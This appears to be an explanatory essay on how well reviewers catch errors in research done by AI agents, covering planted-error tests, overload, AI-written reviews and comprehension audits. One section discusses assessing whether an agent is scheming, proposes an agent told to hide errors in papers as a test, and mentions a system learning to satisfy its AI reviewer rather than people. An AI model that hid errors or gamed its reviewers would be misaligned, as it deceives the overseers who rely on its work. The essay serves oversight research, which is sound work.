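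A checklist looks more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers used an online tool to check nine aspects of a randomised trial report, though none had reviewed one before. On average, they classified 6.39 aspects correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review and 4.5 expected from random guessing. The tool covered what a paper must report, so it wouldn't help reviewers find errors that nobody had thought to list.

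### Errors that surface later

People who use a result can find errors in it that nobody planted. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a finding that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. The reviewers let these references through, although checking whether a reference exists takes a minute.

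A group can collect such cases systematically. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others to look back at every defect discovered and record how serious it was, how long it took to surface and how much review it had received. If the hypothetical group's experts spent three days on a draft and another team later found that its main experiment used the wrong data, the group would learn which part of the review had failed.

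Waiting for later use to expose errors takes time. Naito gives the example of a 2020 paper, based on data nobody could verify, that led the World Health Organization to pause part of a major trial of the drug hydroxychloroquine before the paper was retracted. Later use also tests results unevenly, so an error in a draft that nobody uses may never surface, although one in a popular method probably will. A low number of known errors can therefore mean that the review works or that few people have tried the results.

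### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Reviewers of a proposal have to predict how the research will turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested those predictions by having people do the research. They took ideas about language models from their earlier comparison of human and AI proposals, in which reviewers preferred the AI ones.

The study recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from the topics they had chosen. Nineteen received ideas from human experts and 24 received ideas from the AI agent. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

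| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score of the AI ideas fell by almost two points, about three times as much as that of the human ideas, and this difference was statistically significant. The AI ideas went from scoring higher than the human ideas on every measure to scoring lower on all of them, but the final differences were too small to be statistically significant with 43 projects.

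For an organiser, the scores of individual ideas matter more than the comparison between human and AI ideas. In most cases, an idea's score before the research correlated weakly with its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed more exciting at first tended to seem less exciting once the reviewers saw the results.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the research was done, many assumed that the method would work and scored the idea on that basis. Afterwards, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and unsuitable measures, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. Six AI ideas were tested without a planned human evaluation because it was too expensive, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

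The second set of scores is still expert opinion, though better informed. All the ideas were also about prompting language models, so the result may not extend to other kinds of research.

Repeating the test with people is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project, not counting computing and reviews. The hypothetical group could have its agents run the experiments instead, but it would have to include proposals its experts disliked. Otherwise, it would never learn which good ideas the experts had rejected.

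### Why an agent's errors may be harder to find

The planted errors imitate mistakes that somebody already knew to look for. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the errors left in agents' work will be of a different kind. They are concerned with alignment research, where they imagine agents doing more and more of the work needed to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe.

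That research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong for three reasons that build on each other.

If training on human approval leaves the errors people miss, as discussed earlier, faults should be easier to find in places that reviewers rarely examine. The audits by Luo and colleagues fit that prediction. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures in which the audits' accuracy rose from 53.7% to 81.5% when they included records of the work. But a manuscript leaves out most of what happened in any project, so the faults could be hidden even if training had no effect on where they occur.

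ScientistTwo gives closer evidence of the mechanism, because in its second round of revisions only the AI reviewer that had supplied the comments accepted more papers, though this shows a system learning to satisfy a model rather than a person. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that its Purdue team found no major scientific error in the part of the agents' work that they checked. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the argument predicts that human readers will find few of the errors. A better test would take human and agent work that experts had already approved, apply a stricter check such as a Lean proof or a full replication, and compare how many errors the experts had missed in each.

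AI agents that share a model, training data and a reward system may all make the same mistake, and human reviewers share biases too. The evidence on AI reviewers partly supports this. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms far more than people do. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71% of the errors and all the systems together found 93%. Two independent reviewers as good as the best system would have found about 92% between them, which suggests that the systems missed many of the same errors, but not all of them.

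These are errors in reviewing. It is less clear how much agents' errors overlap when they do research, although OpenAI's release contained one clear case, in which a sign error invalidated three manuscripts.

**Sound studies can add up to an overconfident conclusion.** Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming, and ten studies each test it. A study always clears an agent that isn't scheming, and clears a scheming agent half the time. If all ten clear the agent and their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If the studies instead share an assumption that makes them all right or all wrong together, the ten results give only as much evidence as one, and the chance is still 33%. A reader who treats these studies as independent will be far too confident, even if every study reports its own uncertainty correctly.

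The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows how badly people would misjudge the overlap in a real assessment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, while others may be noticed only when the shared assumption fails.

One reply is that science has always contained undetected errors, which researchers correct as they build on the work. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields, but object that a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. The reply is a good one for the hypothetical group, whose errors mostly waste time, so the argument has much less force for them than for a developer deciding whether to release a powerful model.

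Developers could also train agents on tasks with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over to harder tasks without them, but somebody would still have to judge the harder tasks to confirm that it had. Another option is scalable oversight, a family of methods for helping people supervise work they can't judge unaided. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim until the dispute comes down to a point that a person can settle. This helps whenever the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one, but it doesn't yet provide a way to recombine the answers when their uncertainties are connected.

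Bowkis and colleagues also concede that many errors in agents' work are currently easy to catch. They suggest testing the argument by having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, helped by agents, tries to find them. Because the errors would come from an agent, this planted-error study would be more relevant to the hypothetical group than another test with errors chosen by people.

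### When overload makes review nominal

All of this assumes that reviewers are trying to find errors. A review is nominal when the reviewer signs off without doing the checking that a signature implies, and overworked reviewers can end up doing this without deciding to cheat.

According to Naito, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. The hypothetical group needs three times the reviewing time it has, so it can either leave two-thirds of its drafts unread or give each one a third of the time it needs. The second choice is more tempting because every draft still gets a verdict.

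Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects to estimate what hurried checking misses:

chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−time spent / average time needed to find it)

Suppose ten of the 40 drafts contain a serious error, and an expert who keeps looking needs three days on average to find one.

| Time per draft | Errors found | Errors missed |
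|---|---|---|
| Three days | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| One day | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Two hours | 0.8 | 9.2 |

As the reviews get shorter, the experts report fewer errors. Someone who looks only at those reports will think that the agents have improved.

The best evidence that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito's own model of overload is theoretical, with assumed growth rates, but the patent result doesn't depend on it.

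The drop in review comments that Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source AI projects fits the same pattern. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, a second person consistently reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. But the number of comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of its earlier level, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. A manager who tracked only whether a review took place would have seen no decline for changes with no sign of AI use. By mid-2026, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that submitted in bulk.

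Reviewers can miss errors because they trust the drafter too much, just as they can when they have too little time. Lijo had an AI model check short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, that another AI had drafted. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment involved one model and no people, so it illustrates how too much trust can lead to missed errors but doesn't measure how strongly experts would react.

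### Reviews that a model wrote

Overloaded reviewers can also hand the job to a language model. Pangram, a firm that detects AI-written text, analysed the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. According to *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), it classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) gives the total as 75,800 reviews, so Pangram classed 21% as fully AI-generated.

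How close this is to the truth depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human writing and how often it misses AI writing:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a detector catches 95% of AI reviews and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a result of 21% is close to the true share. If it wrongly flags 5%, the true share is about 18%. Missed cases can distort the result much more. *Science or Slop?* (2026) tested another detector, Binoculars, on whole papers. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, Binoculars caught only 24% of the AI-generated papers, and at those rates a result of 21% would imply a true share of 84%. Pangram's tool may be far more accurate, and reviews differ from papers, but a percentage from any detector means little without its error rates.

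Correctly flagging AI text in a review also doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the paper. One reviewer may have studied it for a day and asked a model to turn rough notes into prose, while another may have uploaded it and pasted in the answer. The second is a review in name only, but a person can write an equally empty one without AI. *Flooded Zones Part 1* notes that a flagged review isn't necessarily wrong either. The main danger for organisers is miscounting human opinions, because a conference that believes it has three on a paper may have one, plus two from similar models.

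### Questioning the people responsible

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed the comprehension audit, a more direct way to detect nominal oversight. It tests whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. They designed it for companies developing the most advanced models, where agents already write most of the code.

An independent expert auditor picks a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The auditor studies the records, then questions the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI agents did. The session resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team gets too little notice to study for it and can't use AI to produce answers.

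The required depth depends on the subject:

| Subject | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Design, code and the process followed | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and evidence of care |
| Why the model behaves as it does internally | No more than the field as a whole understands |

For each important aspect of the work, at least one team member must be able to answer questions. The team passes, passes conditionally with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or fails. After a failure, the team stops developing that work, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, and nobody is disciplined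 for a poor answer, since people who fear punishment would hide what they don't know.

When Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal, nobody had tried it at an AI company, and their two worked examples are fictional. They outline a pilot of 22 audits. If a tenth of the work would fail an audit, a pilot of that size would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit in total.

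Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if every team passes the pilot, the result won't show whether the staff understand their work or the audit can't tell when they don't. They plan to measure whether two auditors give the same grades, but agreement won't show which explanation is right. To test the audit, a company could include someone who has only skimmed the work and see whether the auditors notice.

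An audit of understanding also doesn't establish whether the work is correct. Under the proposed rules, an error of scientific judgement doesn't count against the team, so people can pass by clearly explaining a mistaken conclusion. Still, someone who can't say what an experiment did could not have checked it. The hypothetical group could use a small version of the audit on its own reviewers. A few days after an expert approves a draft, a colleague could spend half an hour asking how the main result was obtained and what would have made the expert reject the draft.

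### Warning signs to measure

The time reviewers spend on each item is the easiest sign to record. *BMJ* reviewers in one of the training trials took just under two hours per manuscript, and the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues averaged 52.5 minutes on a short paper. An expert who finishes a 60-page draft with code and logs in 40 minutes has almost certainly not checked it. Review time should also rise with length and difficulty, so a reviewer who spends 40 minutes on every draft is probably following a routine. However, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open while they do something else.

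An approval rate that barely changes is another warning sign. If the group's experts review 13 drafts a month and 60% deserve approval in the long run, luck alone will typically move the monthly rate by about 14 percentage points. A rate that stays within a point or two all year suggests that the experts are following a quota or a habit. The rate should also change with the quality of the drafts, which the organiser can test by mixing in drafts from an older, weaker agent and seeing whether approvals fall. A high rate isn't a bad sign in itself, since good work deserves approval.

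Both signs can mislead, so the group should also plant errors. Each month, somebody who won't review the drafts could put one serious error into each of two drafts the experts are already due to read, and keep the originals. The errors should include some that reviewers tend to miss, such as a deleted warning or code that doesn't do what the text describes. The experts should know about the tests but not which drafts contain the errors. When an expert doesn't report an error, the organiser should first ask whether they saw it but thought it not worth mentioning. The organiser should also count objections to sound passages, so that experts don't protect their record by objecting to everything.

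After a year, the group would have 24 results. If the experts found 18 of the 24 planted errors, their detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 90%. This estimate is imprecise, but a sudden drop in detection would show up much sooner. Experts who usually catch three-quarters of planted errors will miss three in a row less than 2% of the time, so three straight misses are a good reason to cut the number of drafts before anyone approves another.
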